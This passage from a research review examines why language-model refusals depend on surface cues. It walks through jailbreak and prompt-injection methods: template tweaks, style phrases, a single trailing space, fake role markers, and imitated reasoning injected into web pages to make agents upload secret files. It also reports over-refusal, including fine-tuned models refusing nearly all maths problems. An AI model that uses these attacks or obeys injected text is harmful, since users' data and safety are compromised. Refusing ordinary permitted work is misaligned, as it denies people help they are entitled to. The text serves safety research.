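The refusal experiment used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. The researchers added a sentence before or after each request. Some sentences used a template from chain-of-thought data, in which the answers spell out their reasoning, and others used a template from maths data. The chain-of-thought data contains no refusals, so its template might lead the model to treat the request as something it always answers.

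The model refused 40% of the requests when nothing was added. With the exact chain-of-thought wording in front, it refused 2.5%. The full set of refusal rates is less tidy:

| Version of the added sentence | Chain-of-thought, before request | Chain-of-thought, after request | Maths, before request | Maths, after request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
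| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The template is a poor explanation for the large fall to 2.5%. The synonym version has the same sequence of parts of speech and roughly the same meaning, but it lowered refusals only to 35.7%. The paraphrase, which has a different template, lowered them about as much, to 34.9%. Almost the whole effect therefore depends on the exact words. By the researchers' scheme, this looks more like a memorised prompt than a learned template. That is plausible because FlanV2 reuses fixed wordings, so its training examples pair the same words with the same grammar every time.

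The maths results contradict the explanation more directly. Maths data presumably contains few refusals too, so maths templates should also have made the model more compliant, but refusals rose in eight of the ten maths conditions. The paper says that maths templates still reduce refusals, though less severely, and its table marks the changes for the exact wording with downward arrows, even though refusals rose there from 40% to 48% and 65%.

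There was also no control in which the added text followed no particular template. Random words in front of the request cut refusals to 21.5%, a bigger drop than synonyms produced, so part of the effect could come from having any distracting text there. The exact wording is also an instruction, so it may give the model another task, which would be a case of competing objectives. Testing a fluent instruction of the same length, with a template equally common in all domains, would help to separate these possibilities.

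The model refused only 40% of the plain requests, so the results might be quite different for a model that refuses nearly all of them. The experiment also counted refusals rather than harmful answers.

Shaib and colleagues give individual examples for OpenAI's models rather than a large test. In one, GPT-4o-mini gave advice on deliberately failing a job interview, a request that OLMo-2's safety data marks as one to refuse. OpenAI may not have intended its model to refuse this request, and Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that its refusal policy may be finer-grained.

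According to Zewe, the team did not test any remedies but may try adding a wider variety of templates to the training data.

### Requests that specify a style

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, did test a remedy of this kind. The group, which shares two members with Shaib's, studied phrases that ask for a particular style of answer, such as "create a list of". Many benchmark requests contain one. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove these phrases from 2,134 harmful requests in seven benchmarks, then sent both versions to 36 models. The ASR was higher for the original requests in 32 of the models. Scoring with two other automated judges produced a similar pattern.

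Removing the phrase often leaves a fragment, though, which may not make clear what the model should do. It can also remove part of what makes the request harmful. For example, one benchmark request asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and the shortened version no longer mentions a script. To avoid these problems, Xiao and colleagues also took 50 harmful aims and added each of six style phrases to them. Averaged over the 36 models, asking for a list raised the ASR by only 1.5 points, while asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7. Asking for a legal document raised it in fewer than half of the models.

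Xiao and colleagues think that models learn to associate a style with harmless intent when it appears in many harmless training examples. In the instruction data for the OLMo models, they found that style phrases that raised the ASR shared more word pairs with the training examples than phrases that did not. But instruction data must contain far more requests for lists than for Shakespearean English, so this explanation wrongly predicts that asking for a list raises the ASR more. Mismatched generalisation explains the difference between these two styles better, since safety training probably includes very few refusals in Shakespearean English.

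Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence for their explanation. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,000 harmless instructions, phrased as requests for lists in one version and for poems in another. The training raised the attack success rate in every style, but raised it most when the harmful requests asked for the style the copy had been trained on. Mixing in instructions without a style phrase reduced the effect. Because the copies differed mainly in the style of their training examples, the style very likely caused the difference in their attack success rates.

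They also checked whether the model was responding to the wording or to what the phrase asked for. After the model was trained on requests for lists, the ASR rose considerably for harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, but much less for those that only shared the opening word "create". This is almost the reverse of the OLMo-2 result, which depended mostly on the exact words. One possible reason is that a style phrase specifies what kind of answer to write, so a model trained on it learns a habit that any request for that style can trigger.

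The remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 refusals of harmful requests phrased in the same style as the fine-tuning data. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on 10,000 requests for poems raised the ASR on harmful requests for poems by 39 points. Mixing in 50 ordinary safety examples reduced the rise to 17 points, and using 50 matched examples instead brought the ASR slightly below its starting level. This is consistent with *Mood Matters*, where varied safety data helped. But matching made little difference for lists or for a realistic dataset with a mixture of styles, where ordinary safety examples had already brought the ASR below its starting level. Matching seems to matter most for styles that the ordinary safety examples don't cover.

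### Harmless wording that triggers refusal

Safety data can also teach the opposite association, between harmless wording and refusal. Harmful training requests contain harmless wording too, and a model that learns to refuse the whole request may also refuse the harmless parts when they appear elsewhere. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from such requests while keeping the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B with its earlier safety training removed. It refused 4% of the harmless versions before fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions, and 71% afterward. The rate dropped to 45% when the researchers reworded the harmless versions to share less with the originals, so refusal depended partly on how closely a request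 resembled the training examples.

Fine-tuning with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions also made this model refuse 96% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, none of which it had refused before. Most of these problems have little in common with harmful requests, so the model had probably come to refuse almost anything unfamiliar. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, refusals on GSM8K fell to 1%, but ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 1% to 8%. The model also still refused 56% of the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors, compared with 10% before any fine-tuning. All these rates come from checking responses for stock refusal phrases.

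Other researchers have found links involving single words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly individual words push a model towards refusal. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes a one-word attack on models that process images as well as text. The attack exploits links between words in the question and safe responses in the fine-tuning data.

### Stock refusals in the answers

The answers in safety training data also have regularities. *Refuse without Refusal* compares models trained to give a stock refusal followed by a reason with models trained to give only the reason. When refusing a request, the models trained with the stock sentence were influenced by words with little bearing on its content in about 90% of cases, while those trained on reasons alone relied on meaningful words in over 97%. Training with a fixed opening that had no safety-related language also produced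 more needless refusals than training on reasons alone, so the repetition itself seems to encourage models to rely on superficial cues.

People's preferences can reinforce the habit. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, looked for features that predict which of two answers is marked as better in a safety dataset. Answers with apologetic wording had about 25 times higher odds of being preferred than answers without it, and answers with eight or more line breaks had roughly double the odds of being rejected. These are correlations, and the right answer to a harmful request often includes an apology. But a model trained to predict these preferences could get most of them right by rewarding apologies without judging whether the request was harmful.

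Some safety filters appear to have learned this kind of shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that refusal wording at the start of a harmful answer could make all seven filters with reported results label the answer harmless. WildGuardMix, the training data for the WildGuard classifier, has no answers to harmful requests that combine refusal wording with harmful content. A second dataset has 114, or 0.58% of its refusals. The same shortcut could explain why WildGuard, as the judge in *Mood Matters*, usually erred towards recording refusals. If so, WildGuard would undercount attacks whose answers begin with a disclaimer.

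## Chat templates and where the refusal decision is made

Sentence patterns vary between requests, but a chat model receives every request in the same layout, called the chat template. Software applies this template before the model processes the text. Suppose someone types "How do I descale a kettle?" into a chatbot. The software starts with the developer's general instructions, placed between an opening marker and a closing one. It then adds the question, between a marker that opens the user's turn and one that closes it. Finally, it adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, with nothing after it. The model continues the text from there, most likely with advice about kettles.

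Many of these markers are special tokens that developers add to the model's vocabulary and that don't occur in ordinary writing. Developers normally put their instruction-tuning and refusal examples into the template, so a model learns to act as an assistant, and to refuse, within one layout, which users don't have to follow. The model receives a single stream of tokens with no separate record of who wrote which part, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the whole stream, including the markers.

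### Departing from the template

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this weakness. It tested eight models on the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a common benchmark. Some of its attacks altered or removed the template's markers, and others extended the user's text into the space reserved for the model's answer. The table gives each attack's highest ASR across its variants, as scored by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2.

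| Model | Plain request | Markers altered or removed | Text in the answer's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4% | 40% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 56% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 13% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 78% | 66% |
| Gemini Pro | 2% | not possible | 91% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | not possible | 83% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | not possible | 48% |

Writing the start of the model's answer looks like competing objectives. The model has to continue an answer that already seems to comply, and refusals depend heavily on an answer's first few tokens. Removing the chat template's markers looks more like mismatched generalisation, since few refusals in the model's training lacked them.

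However, the exact markers seem to matter less than this suggests. When Jiang and colleagues replaced Llama 3's template with one from another developer, the ASR stayed below 2%, compared with 50% when they removed all the markers. Llama 3 may refuse as long as the text looks like some kind of conversation. Vicuna was less consistent and gave harmful answers to 38% of requests in a template from OpenAI.

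Removing the markers can also make a model's answers worse. For Vicuna, a judge that looked for refusal phrases counted 91% of these attacks as successes, while Llama Guard 2 counted 40%. Some of the difference could come from gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of template attacks, found that Llama 3 8B often produced meaningless repetition without its template, and that its accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell by 30%.

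To fix the weakness, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of their attacks. After 20 passes through the data, the most successful attack worked on 6.4% of the held-out requests. But Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. They describe this as a significant loss of helpfulness, from about the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to below the 7-billion-parameter one.

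This is weak evidence for a general trade-off, because it comes from one model and a small change in one score. Adding an instruction to behave responsibly lowered the score almost as much, to 6.07, but stopped far fewer attacks. The test also used the same kinds of attack as the training, so it can't show whether the protection would extend to other changes in the template.

### A single space after the template

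An accidental change to a template can also stop a model from refusing. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) mistakenly added a space at the end of Vicuna's template while working on something else, and found that the model began to answer harmful requests. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, they then tested eight open models on 100 requests from AdvBench. With the space added, the ASR rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM 6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral 7B. It stayed at 0% for Llama 2 and rose only to 3% for Llama 3.

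Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as vulnerable, but two of the six are doubtful. MPT went from 15% to 21% and Falcon from 73% to 84%, and with 100 requests, chance could account for changes that small. The judge searched only for refusal phrases, although its labels matched the researchers' on 74 of the 80 answers they checked by hand.

The researchers' explanation is that a habit from pretraining overrides the refusal. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, usually join a space to the word after it, so a lone space is a rare token that occurs only in certain contexts. In 10,000 samples of web text, numbers followed a lone space more often than any other kind of token. A model trained on such text may therefore predict a number after a lone space, and a number at the start of an answer looks like the start of a list. When the researchers added the space, most of the models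 began many answers with a number, which none of them had done before.

Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 splits text in the same way as Vicuna and was unaffected. Llama 2 normally starts its answers with a space, so its fine-tuning may have taught it what to do after one. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space token to the examples for one copy. The extra space produced an attack success rate of 23% in that copy and 99% in the other. Adding punctuation marks instead of a space still worked on the copy trained with the space token.

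The fine-tuning result is good evidence that small layout details in training affect when a model refuses. The evidence about lists is weaker because the researchers didn't check whether making a model start with a number, without the space, would have the same effect.

### How refusal comes to depend on the template

Several years of jailbreaks had suggested that refusal is fragile but could not show which part of the input it depends on. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in six open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A model processes text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The template markers before a request therefore carry no information about it, but the markers between the request and the answer can collect information from all of it. The researchers call these later markers the template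 region and suspected that models judge whether a request is harmful mainly from the information collected there.

They first measured attention, the weight that each attention head gives to earlier tokens. For every head, they added up the weight that the last token before the answer gave to the request and to the template region. They used harmful requests from JailbreakBench and harmless ones of the same length, and compared the averages:

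attention shift = weight on region (harmful) − weight on region (harmless)

The distribution of attention shifts across heads had a long tail of large increases for the template region and a long tail of large decreases for the request. One head in Llama 3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the marker naming the assistant when the request was harmful.

Attention weights don't show whether the information affects the decision, so Leong and colleagues also changed the activations. This method is called activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request but replaced some of the information its heads were reading with the corresponding information from a harmless request. In one condition they replaced what the heads read from the request, and in the other what they read from the template region. A probe then scored how closely the model's final activation resembled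 its activation for harmless requests:

effect = compliance score (after replacement) − compliance score (before)

Replacing the information from the template region in a few heads raised the score substantially, while doing the same with the request's information made little difference. In most of the models, a large gap remained as the researchers added more heads.

The experiment shows that the last token gets its information about harm mostly from the template tokens and only a little directly from the request. The request still matters, because the template tokens have already taken in information from it by that point, and the experiment left that earlier step unchanged. Other decisions about an answer, such as which language to write it in, might also rely mostly on the template tokens. The study compares only harmful and harmless requests, so it can't establish whether safety is special.

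The researchers then applied the replacement while the models wrote full answers to requests from HarmBench, another benchmark. They kept the request and the template the same and changed only the information the models read from the template tokens. With this change, the models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. The difference was largest for the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted the jailbreaks fairly well. Leong and colleagues suggest that apparently strong safety training can depend heavily on this shortcut.

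### What jailbreaks do to the template tokens

Those three jailbreaks all leave the template unchanged. One uses a handwritten prompt, one has another model revise the request repeatedly, and one adds an optimised suffix. To see how they work, Leong and colleagues used probes to track the signal of harm at the template tokens of Llama 3 8B. When an attack failed, the signal started low and rose sharply in the middle layers to about the level of an ordinary harmful request, whereas it rose only a little when an attack succeeded.

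They interpret this as a loss of information about harm, but the probe can't distinguish harm from refusal because it compares harmful requests, which the model normally refuses, with harmless ones, which it normally answers. If harm and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues found, the successful attacks might have suppressed only the refusal signal, while the model still represented the request as harmful a few tokens earlier.

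Leong and colleagues also tried what they call detaching the safety mechanism from the template. They took a probe trained on the template tokens and applied it to each token of the answer as the model wrote it. If the probe's score passed a threshold, they added the harmfulness direction to the activation, which made the model more likely to refuse:

new activation = activation + α × harmfulness direction, if the score is above λ

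Here α sets the strength of the push and λ is the threshold. On Gemma-2 9B, the intervention reduced the ASR of the three attacks from 62%–94% to 0%–12%. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the ASR of the suffix attack from 30% to 3% and that of the repeated revisions from 57% to 16%. The handwritten prompt never worked on this model, even without the intervention.

"Detaching" is a slightly misleading name, because the intervention leaves the original decision at the template unchanged and adds another check during the answer. The researchers call it a proof of concept and say it does not remove the shortcut. The comparison includes only attacks, so it does not measure how often the check would interrupt a harmless answer.

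Their findings suggest that removing the markers weakens refusal because it removes the tokens where the decision normally forms. A different template would still provide tokens in the same position, which might be why Llama 3 kept refusing when Jiang's group swapped its template. Neither group tested this directly. Writing in the space reserved for the model's answer leaves those tokens intact, so that attack must work in some other way.

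### Templates in later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chat model for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that how much the refusals weaken depends on the chat template. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the school maths problems in GSM8K, then tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. One template had only the standard markers, and another also had a safety prompt, an instruction at the start to be safe.

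| Template in training | Template in testing | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Markers only | 3% | 20% |
| No fine-tuning | With safety prompt | 0% | 7% |
| Markers only | Markers only | 11% | 33% |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 18% | 34% |
| Markers only | With safety prompt | 1% | 30% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and testing was worse than leaving it out of both. Fine-tuning without it and adding it at test time was safest, and kept most of the improvement in maths. Lyu and colleagues suggest that any habit of compliance a model learns in fine-tuning is most likely to appear when the same template is used again. Xiao's group found a similar effect when they trained models on requests in a particular style.

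The remedy only partly protects against an optimised suffix attack. The model fine-tuned without the safety prompt and tested with it gave harmful answers 15% of the time, up from 2% before fine-tuning but below the 37% for the model fine-tuned and tested without the prompt.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on online services, where the provider adds its own template around the user's input, which disrupts simple template attacks. In a local imitation of such a service with four open-weight models, the attacks from *ChatBug* had an average ASR of less than 30%. An attack designed to cope with the provider's template averaged about 62%. Replacing its special tokens with randomly chosen ordinary ones reduced this to 29%, so the special tokens account for much of the effect.

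On a public platform, the attack raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 405B from 14% to 94%. These tests used SORRY-Bench, which includes some debatably harmful requests. The attack worked especially well on categories such as legal advice, which includes a request for a lease for a house in New Jersey. In a check of 50 answers to the attack, people disagreed with 16% of the automated judge's positive verdicts and 20% of its negative ones.

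Shen and colleagues used a program to search for variations of the template that weaken refusal. They tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, 11 of which had complied with fewer than 3% of the plain requests. With the best template for each model, the ASR averaged 90.5%, and accuracy on knowledge questions hardly changed. The ASR was 98.2% when a request counted as a success if any of the five best templates worked.

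The lower figure is more reliable, because the judge wrongly flagged 8% of harmless answers and each extra template adds another chance for a false flag. The search also picked its best templates using the same requests used for the final score.

Shen and colleagues then varied one part of Llama 2 7B's template at a time. Every part had some effect, with an ASR ranging from 27% for the labels that name the speaker to 60% for the text of the messages. Changing the messages or the developer's instructions also changes the content, so the clearest evidence about format comes from the boundary markers. Changing only these markers reached an ASR of 55%, compared with 13% for altering or removing markers in the earlier study, though the new search tried many more variations.

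### Protecting the template

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can assemble the template itself and accept only the message from the user. It can also strip special tokens from the message so users can't insert their own markers. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, stripping these tokens reduced their attack's average ASR from about 62% to 26%.

But stripping works only on the tokens in the provider's list. On open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues found that text made entirely of ordinary tokens could bring the ASR back to about its original level. Finding such text requires the model's weights, which are public for these models even when a company hosts them. Stripping also doesn't remove ordinary text that imitates the style of another role.

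Neither measure protects an open-weight model on someone else's computer, since the user controls the template and can switch off any stripping. Its protection has to come from training. Shen and colleagues recommend training on a variety of templates but did not test this. The idea is plausible because training on varied grammar worked in *Mood Matters*, though it also made the model worse at refusing plain commands.

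### Models with hidden templates

The evidence about closed models is much less direct. The 2024 results for Claude and Gemini depended on interfaces that let developers write part of the model's answer, an option that providers can remove. Zhu and colleagues say that their attack does not apply to chatbots built on proprietary models, because users don't know the special tokens. Through developer interfaces, they raised the ASR from 23% to 56% for GPT-4.1 and from 24% to 59% for Claude Opus 4. But the providers applied the templates themselves and the attack inserted no special tokens, so these results don't show what would happen if someone edited the templates. A persuasion attack had a higher ASR on GPT-4.1, at 68%.

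Shen and colleagues took templates that had worked on open models and pasted them into messages to five commercial models. The best template for each model had an attack success rate that averaged 63% on 100 requests. The real template still surrounded each message, so the pasted one may have worked only as an elaborate prompt. They don't report how often these models answered the plain requests, or how often they answered prompts with the same content but no template markup.

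Outsiders can't test whether a closed model's refusals depend on its template tokens, because repeating the experiments by Leong and colleagues requires access to the model's activations. If the refusals do depend on those tokens, hiding the template would stop users from editing them, but users could still weaken the signal the tokens receive by changing only the request, as successful jailbreaks on Llama 3 did.

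## Text that sounds like another speaker

The markers in a chat template label each stretch of text with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person typing, and assistant for the model's answers. Reasoning models have a separate role for the reasoning they write before answering. Agents, models that can operate software such as a browser or an email account, also have a role for tool output, the text this software returns.

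Roles differ in authority. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the agent should do what the user asks and treat the page as information. But the page might contain an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. If the agent follows it, this is a prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from a low-authority source as if it came from a higher-authority one. Some jailbreaks work the same way, except that the user is the attacker rather than the victim, and passes off their own text as something more authoritative to get a harmful answer.

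### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI responded by ranking the roles and training models to follow the ranking. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. In their ranking, system text comes first, then user text, then tool output. OpenAI later split the top level to distinguish its own system messages from those of outside developers.

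Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. They start with the set of all possible responses and go through the roles from highest to lowest authority, updating the set each time:

new set = old set ∩ responses that this role's instructions permit, if the two overlap

new set = old set, if they do not

Suppose the system prompt requires answers in Spanish. If the user asks for a poem, the model should write it in Spanish. If the user asks for an answer in English, no response satisfies both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's choice of language.

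Read literally, this rule would allow many prompt injections, because emailing someone's files doesn't conflict with summarising a page. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by treating unrelated instructions as conflicts too, and by assuming a model should ignore every instruction it finds in tool output.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across different roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting ones, they mostly trained it to answer as if the lower-authority instruction were absent. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack not included in the training. The model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests designed to resemble attacks.

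This training makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model's training gives text more influence once software puts it under a privileged label. The same should happen if the software labels the text correctly but the model treats it as coming from a more privileged role.

### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models routinely mistake the source of a text because they infer it from how the text sounds and give little weight to its label. The paper calls this role confusion.

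Testing the idea required measuring which role a model's activations assign to a piece of text. A probe trained on conversations wouldn't work, because style and label go together in conversations. User text often contains questions, for example, and reasoning text is often terse analysis, so the probe could learn to recognise the style, the label or both.

Ye and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which only the role tags (the markers that open and close each role's text) varied. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and wrapped a copy of each passage in each role's tags. They ran the model on every copy, recorded its activations for the passage but not the tags, and trained a probe at each layer to predict the role from those activations. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. The researchers also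 added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

For each new token, the probe divides a total of 100% among the roles. The score for reasoning, for example, is:

reasoning score = P(role is reasoning | activation)

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's text scored 3%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the model's reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

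Another experiment tested four open-weight models on 200 conversations in which text written by users was placed inside the tags for tool output. The text scored 76% to 88% as user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% as tool output. If the tags determined the role, it should have scored close to 100% as tool output. The wrong tags lowered the score for user text by only 3 to 12 percentage points.

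These results are good evidence that style and tags affect the same part of a model's internal representation, because a probe trained only on the effect of tags also responds to style. They are weaker evidence that models mostly ignore the tags. Each probe is linear and reads the role from particular directions in the activations, so a model could store the true label in directions that the probe doesn't use. Ye and colleagues also kept only probes that identified roles correctly in real conversations, where style and tags agree, so this check may have favoured probes that are sensitive to style.

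Tests of behaviour suggest that tags matter more than the probe scores imply. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. It compared how often a model followed the system's instruction over the user's with how often it followed the first of two user instructions. Putting the instruction in the system role made gpt-oss-20b follow it 20 points more often, and Gemma-4-31B 45 points more often. It made Llama 3.1 8B follow it 29 points less often. The label therefore affects what gpt-oss-20b does, even though its probe scores hardly changed with the tags. The two studies tested different roles, though, since Ye's group mainly examined user text, reasoning and tool output.

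For the system role, position also seems to matter. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a text, its system score, measured from gpt-oss-20b's activations, was about 5%, while untagged text at the very start scored close to 100%. A change of language can also help a model keep roles apart, even though it doesn't indicate which text has more authority. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-authority instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages, though the average gain was only 3 points.

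### Imitating the model's own reasoning

Models learn to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning, so an attacker can gain a lot by imitating that reasoning. Ye and colleagues devised an attack that put such imitations in a user message or web page, and the model treated them as its own reasoning.

They tried it on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The six OpenAI models they tested gave harmful answers to between 0% and 4% of the plain requests. With the imitation reasoning added, the attack success rate rose above 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for three models in the GPT-5 family. It was between 74% and 92% for three models from other developers.

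The attack also worked on agents summarising web pages. An ordinary injected command to upload a file of secrets succeeded on 0% to 2% of pages for most of the models and on 26% for gpt-oss-20b. Adding imitation reasoning to the command raised success to between 56% and 70%.

This has a similar effect to writing the start of the model's answer, as in *ChatBug*, but here the attacker cannot write in the space reserved for the answer. The imitation has to work from inside a user message or a web page, with the correct tags around it.

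Two experiments suggest that models comply with imitation reasoning more because of its style than because its argument is persuasive. Absurd justifications for complying worked about as well as plausible ones, with average success rates of 60% and 63%. And when the researchers had a language model restate each argument in ordinary prose, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A persuasive argument should survive paraphrase much better.

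Paraphrasing can still weaken an argument by accident, and the same language model wrote the imitations, reworded them and judged the answers. A test of more limited rewording on gpt-oss-20b helps with the first concern. Changing only the sentence structure reduced the success rate from 61% to 26% and the reasoning score from 79% to 42%. Changing only the pronouns reduced the success rate to 58% and the reasoning score to 75%, so the change that lowered the score more also lowered success more. The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful because the same model's success rate was above 80% in the main experiment, not 61%.

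### Whether role confusion causes compliance

If role confusion explains these attacks, the probe's scores should predict which attempts succeed. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b by the reasoning score of the added text. Half the attempts used the original imitations and half used the reworded versions. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest-scoring group.

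Much of this rise could come from mixing the two versions. The original imitations had both higher reasoning scores and higher success rates, so the low-scoring groups must be mostly reworded attempts and the high-scoring groups mostly originals. Anything else that the rewording changed would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the score predicts success among the originals alone.

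Their experiment with agents deals with this problem better. They used one fixed command to upload a file and placed it in 212 different framings. Some framings claimed that the command came from the user, some claimed another source, and some claimed nothing. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command had the lowest user scores and 70% of the time when it had the highest. The researchers then fitted a regression to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the claim:

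log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + adjustment for the claimed source

The user score runs from 0 to 1. With the claimed source held fixed, an increase of 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so the score helps predict success beyond what the claimed source alone can predict. But the framings also differ in layout and punctuation, which could affect both the score and the agent's behaviour without one causing the other.

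Ye and colleagues didn't test for causation by steering along the probe's direction. This matters because a direction can predict behaviour very well yet have little influence on it, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Their best probe predicted with 97% accuracy whether the model would obey the system or the user in a conflict, compared with 80% for a prediction from the conflict's type and wording. They then steered the model in four kinds of conflict, where it normally obeyed the system 13% of the time. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 16%, while steering along an average of four other probe directions raised it to 53%.

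An outside test gives the prediction claim moderate support. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to two other open-weight models and measured how well the probes' scores separated prompt injections from harmless inputs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes' AUROC for successful attacks was 0.82 on a Qwen model and 0.80 on a Gemma model, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. A measure of how far the model's attention shifts from the original task to the injected text did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89.

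Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, measured how much the injected text resembled system text, whereas Ye's group measured how much it resembled user text or reasoning. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, so the successful and failed attacks differ in wording as well as outcome.

The probe experiments cover only open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The attack also worked on closed models such as GPT-5. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, but the evidence for closed models is only behavioural.

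### Recognising roles or recognising attacks

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model can resist a prompt injection. It can identify a command as coming from a web page and ignore it for that reason, however the command is phrased. Or it can recognise a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, from examples in its training. They call the second memorisation and think current models mostly depend on it, partly because human attackers have succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

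Memorisation also has a drawback when there is no attack. If a model can't identify who made a request, it can only become less likely to comply with every request to upload a file, including the user's. Similarly, a model that learns to rely less on text resembling its reasoning may also rely less on its actual reasoning.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested how newer models keep track of who said what. They showed a model a conversation and asked whether the message containing a particular short snippet was a tool result. In one condition, the real tags were correct but the content misleadingly resembled another role. In the other, the content was random web text, and ordinary text imitating a template's markers suggested the wrong role. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong in the first condition but often wrong in the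 second. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

Style is therefore only one of the cues models use, and its importance varies by model. The comparison probably overstates the effect of imitation markers somewhat, because the researchers tried several kinds on each model and kept the most effective one.

The researchers also tested both cues together. They built a set of everyday agent tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, and put a fake user message inside the tool output. The message got the agent to do a different task more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it worked 72.5% of the time.

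They also compared fake user messages with real ones on malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the request came from the user and 29.7% when it came from a fake message. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 49.8% and 47.8%. Fake messages therefore had about as much authority as real ones in both models, although Claude Opus 4.8 obeyed them less often (22.0% against 34.8%). In all these tests, the attacker could insert any text into the tool output. A product that filters or alters such text could be harder to attack.

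Edelman and colleagues attribute the failure to a spurious correlation. In training conversations, a message's style, surrounding text and real tags nearly always indicate the same role, so a model can do well by relying on any of them. Training doesn't push it towards the tags, the only cue an attacker can't fake. This is a case of mismatched generalisation, much like the association OLMo-2 learned between sentence templates and particular relations.

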